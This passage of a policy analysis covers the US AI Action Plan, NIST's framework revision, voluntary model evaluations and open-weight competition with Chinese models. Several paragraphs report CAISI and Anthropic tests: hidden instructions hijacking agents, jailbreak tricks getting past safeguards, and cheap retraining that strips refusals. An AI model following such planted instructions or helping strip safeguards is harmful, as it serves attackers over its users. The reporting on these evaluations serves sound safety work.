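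NIST can likewise comply with the plan's wording without changing Measure 2.12, because assessing environmental impact covers water use and pollution as well as climate change. If NIST deleted the whole measure, data centre operators would still track their electricity use because they pay for it, but they would have less reason to record its effects on anyone else.

### Free speech and politics

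In the plan, the White House justified the deletions by arguing that AI will influence how children learn and what media people consume, so government policy should not interfere with free expression. The argument is strongest for misinformation, because people disagree about what is false, and a developer may suppress lawful speech if a federal agency lists false content as a risk. Even voluntary advice can have this effect on a company that hopes to sell to the government.

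Critics see the deletions themselves as political. Lima-Strong described the plan as continuing the administration's attacks on diversity initiatives. He expected digital rights groups to oppose the plan's speech proposals because these groups have long argued that the government should not police speech online. In the same part of the plan, the White House also proposed that the government judge what AI models say. It asked NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and it wanted agencies to buy only models free of "ideological bias".

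The free-speech argument also does not explain the whole list. Measuring the emissions from training a model restricts nobody's speech, and neither does asking people from different backgrounds to review a hiring tool. The administration may object to such advice for other reasons, such as that it adds cost or has little to do with safety, but it gives none in this part of the plan.

### The revision so far

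NIST has been slow to revise its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which looked like one of the plan's easiest instructions. It listed a revised framework among its future work in March 2026 and described the framework as "being revised" in June. At the end of August, it still said it would update the Playbook once the revision was done. No finished version is known to have appeared by early December.

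Deleting a few phrases would not take 16 months, so NIST may be planning a broader update, or it may have given the work low priority. A broader update would make sense because NIST wrote the AI RMF before most companies had used generative AI. Companies can still use the 2023 text, including every passage in the table.

NIST has also begun to extend the framework. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, proposed a profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The profile would help operators decide what to require of an AI system and explain those requirements to suppliers. Examples include robots with fail-safe controllers, and software that warns human supervisors and degrades gradually when conditions get worse. All eight examples concern safety, security or reliability, and none involves the subjects the White House wants removed. But the profile will use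 the AI RMF's definitions of the characteristics of trustworthy AI, so changes to those definitions could affect it.

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in their documents. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the legal definition stays the same for now and that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days to draft a definition for Congress.

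NIST soon began to comply. In October, its *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) listed super intelligence alongside cybersecurity and privacy as a source of risk for organisations. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft "SI Report" on attacks against machine learning systems. If NIST also renames the AI RMF, states whose laws refer to NIST documents by title may have to clarify that they mean the renamed versions.

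### Voluntary promises

Critics of deregulation worry that it leaves safety to what companies voluntarily promise. The AI RMF does not resolve this concern, because developers can ignore the framework. Supporters of voluntary guidance reply that AI changes faster than agencies can write rules, and that a company with a reputation to protect has good reason to manage its risks.

In August 2026 the administration adopted a voluntary approach to the most powerful models as well. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the administration finalised a framework for evaluating new models, following an executive order that asks companies to give the government previews before release. Trump had revoked Biden's order, which required companies to report safety tests, 18 months earlier. His administration now wanted some of the same information, but asked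 companies to provide it voluntarily.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the framework tests how well models can hack, and that it came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House met the 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contains, who had seen it or when companies would use it. After officials met large technology companies on 4 August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that cheaper open models would not be covered.

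On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework's text. By then a coalition from the left and right was calling for publication. Start-ups cannot prepare for a review whose terms they do not know, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that secrecy favours the big companies that have read the framework, since the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

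There may be good reasons to keep the tests secret. Publishing detailed hacking exercises could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass. But the White House could publish which models the framework covers, what happens when a model performs dangerously well on the tests, and whether a company can release it anyway. NIST published the AI RMF, so anyone can compare a company's conduct with it. Outsiders cannot do this with the August framework because they don't know what companies have promised.

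## Support for open-weight models

The August framework's exemption for cheaper open models is consistent with earlier policy, as the Biden administration had also decided against restricting open models. Biden's 2023 order required developers to report any model, open or closed, whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and called for a separate NTIA study of open weights.

NTIA responded in July 2024 with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions. The report assessed marginal risk, meaning the danger a released model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. NTIA advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if that risk grew.

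### Why the White House wants open models

In the plan, the White House moved from tolerating open models to promoting them, mostly for practical reasons. A start-up that builds its product on a downloaded model does not depend on one supplier, who could raise prices or withdraw the model. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers and keep patients' records there. Researchers who want to know why a model gave a particular answer need its weights, and sometimes its training data.

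These benefits do not depend on where the model comes from, but the White House's other reason for supporting open models does. It expects them to become global standards in some areas of business and research, and wants the leading ones to be American and "founded on American values", a phrase it does not define.

When the plan came out, American start-ups were already getting the practical benefits from Chinese models, mostly Alibaba's Qwen family, while larger companies were more hesitant to use Chinese models, according to Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*. Its author, Nathan Lambert, had helped write a comment on the plan for the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes open models.

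Developers still decide whether to release a model openly, and Lambert thought American companies released few open models because doing so brought them little business. The plan's five instructions are meant to make open models cheaper to build and easier to use, but the plan does not pay developers to release more of them.

### A market for computing power

The first instruction is for NIST, OSTP and the National Science Foundation (NSF) to work with industry on a "financial market for compute", like those for commodities such as oil. According to Lambert, a start-up that wants 1,000 AI processors often has to commit to two or three years to get a low price.

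Suppose a start-up needs 1,000 processors for three months to train a model, but the cloud company offers only a three-year contract at $2 per processor per hour. Three months would cost $4.4 million at that rate, but the full contract costs $52.6 million, twelve times as much.

Two kinds of trade could help the start-up. In a spot market, it would buy processor time at the day's price when it was ready to train. With a forward contract, it would agree now on a price for processors it would use later. The prices in the table are invented for illustration.

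| Arrangement | Price per processor-hour | Time paid for | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long contract | $2.00 | Three years | $52.6 million |
| Spot purchase | $3.00 | Three months | $6.6 million |
| Forward contract, agreed six months ahead | $3.20 | Three months | $7.0 million |

The spot price is higher per hour, but the start-up pays for far fewer hours. It risks prices rising before it starts. At $5 an hour, the spot bill would be $11 million, while the forward contract would still cost $7 million. A forward contract also helps the seller, since a data centre with guaranteed future income can borrow more easily. A company with a long contract could resell the months it does not need.

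Processor time is harder to trade than oil, however, because chips differ in speed and training a large model requires processors that are close together and connected by fast links. Traders would need an agreed description of what they are buying, which is presumably why the White House gave NIST, a standards agency, a role in the work.

The government also had an example to build on. The San Francisco Compute Company, a start-up, already let customers buy blocks of processor time and resell what they did not use.

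A better market would do more for start-ups than for academics, few of whom have $6.6 million to spend on one training run.

### Researchers and small businesses

For academics, the plan relies on the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot led by NSF that gives researchers computing power, data and models. NSF launched it in January 2024 with other agencies and technology companies, which contribute much of what it provides. The White House asked for more such partnerships and for a "lean and sustainable" operation to run the resource in the long term. NSF took a first step later in 2025 by inviting proposals for a NAIRR operations centre.

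Lambert supported expanding NAIRR but pointed out that it spreads small amounts of computing power over many researchers. This suits studying existing models, but building a strong open model takes a large amount in one place. If the government divides its computing power evenly among universities, none will have enough to build one.

The action plan also directs OSTP to publish a new national plan for AI research, to guide what federal agencies fund. OSTP had already asked the public for ideas in April 2025, so this work would probably have gone ahead without the action plan.

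The last instruction is for NTIA to hold meetings on how to get small and medium-sized businesses to use open models. Lambert had not expected it and thought it would be hard to carry out, but he saw the logic that if more businesses used open models, companies could earn more from supporting them and would have a better reason to release them.

### American releases

OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, on 5 August 2025, 13 days after the plan. But it had announced in March that it would release an open model, and it paid for the work itself. Nvidia has also paid for its own family of open models, Nemotron. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run AI, so it can profit from a model it gives away.

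Federal money more clearly supported open models at Ai2. In August 2025, NSF committed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to help the institute build fully open models for scientists, including the training data and code. The plan was at most partly responsible, since NSF must have begun reviewing so large a project well before July. The sum is small for the purpose. At the hypothetical contract price above, $152 million would rent about 2,900 processors for three years, with nothing left for salaries.

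Lambert gave himself about 18 months from July 2025 to bring about an "American DeepSeek", a fully open American model close to the frontier. He named the goal after the Chinese company whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention that January.

### How good the Chinese models are

The best evidence on whether America leads in open models comes from CAISI, which tests what Chinese models can do as well as checking them for Communist Party talking points.

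On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including gpt-oss, on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity.

The differences in security were larger. CAISI tried to hijack AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, by hiding malicious instructions in the material they worked with. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model followed these instructions 12 times as often as agents using leading American models. When CAISI used a common trick to get around the safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

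Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, credited the plan for the study and said DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". Chinese developers have since narrowed the gap. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the American frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a model released in June by Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

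CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. Because the models being compared had not all been run on the same tests, CAISI used a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A model with a 400-point lead on the resulting scale has ten times the odds of solving a task. These are some of the scores behind the estimate, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
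|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix problems in real public software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into working attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

The Chinese model matches Claude on the science questions but scores far below both American models on PortBench. The PortBench result deserves more weight because CAISI keeps the test private, so no developer can have trained a model on the answers.

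GLM-5.2 also did better on security than DeepSeek's models had. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it, so the 2025 results do not apply to all Chinese models.

All these lags are measured against closed American models, but the White House's aim of leading in open models depends more on how open models compare with each other. GLM-5.2 was judged "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" when Z.ai released it. By that assessment, the United States did not have the leading open model eleven months after the plan.

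Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, soon produced a model, Kimi K3, that was better still at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

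### The House investigation

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report after a seven-month investigation. They found that American businesses, from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026).

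The committees' examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one assistant built on them handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer.

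The finding on price seems to contradict CAISI, which reported in 2025 that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. But that comparison covered only one American model, and prices have changed since. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). A company that wants to summarise customer complaints may not need the better, more expensive model.

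The chairs compared the trend with Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later set up a $5 billion program to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer cuts off the customer, and the committees estimated that replacing one can take months rather than years. Their concern that the models are hard to trace is more convincing, since anyone can modify one, rename it and build it into another product. They also warned that newer Chinese licences require some large users to negotiate separate terms.

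Chinese developers relied partly on American models to get this far, according to the committees. Federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fake accounts to collect answers from American models, then used those answers to copy the models' abilities.

According to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, a list of the AI models inside each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The committees concluded that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete at the price and performance customers want. Members of the president's own party delivered this harsh verdict on the plan's aim 16 months after he adopted it. Congress had also begun work on a bill to promote American open models and publicise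 the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### Weights that nobody can recall

Misuse of open-weight models, including American ones, is harder to stop than misuse of closed models. The developer of a closed model can close a criminal's account or improve the safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model can do neither once people have copies. Users can also retrain a copy until it no longer refuses harmful requests. The House committees put the computing cost of doing this to one recent model at a few thousand dollars.

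That model was GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026 that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

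*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells closed models and so has an interest in this result, but CAISI had already found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2, which never refused to help build an attack in ten tests.

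Criminals are already using open models. The committees cited public reports that an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026 with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attack does not prove that the attacker needed an open model, which is the question under NTIA's test of marginal risk.

Supporters of open models reply that if American ones were closed, people would still have GLM-5.3 on their computers, and American researchers and start-ups would have to choose between renting a closed model and downloading a Chinese one. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers without Z.ai's help, but it had to limit its tests of Kimi K3, which it examined before the weights were released. Fasano and colleagues acknowledged that defenders can use open models too.

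The reply is strongest for models well behind the frontier, because releasing them adds little to what attackers can already get. It is weaker when an open model is the first that anyone can use for serious hacking without restrictions. Anthropic had given its own model with this ability, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3 arrived about five months later. Holding back a model can therefore give defenders useful time, but not much. Britain's AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months in 2025.

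In the plan's section on open models, the White House does not mention this risk, ask developers to test a model before releasing it, or describe an ability that would make a release unwise. Elsewhere in the plan, it tells CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and proposes a centre where companies can share warnings about AI-related cyber threats. It also wants federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. This screening would help whether a would-be attacker used an open or a closed model. CAISI can use its evaluations to warn people about an open model, but not to withdraw it. It published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, almost three weeks after Z.ai's two-week delay ended.
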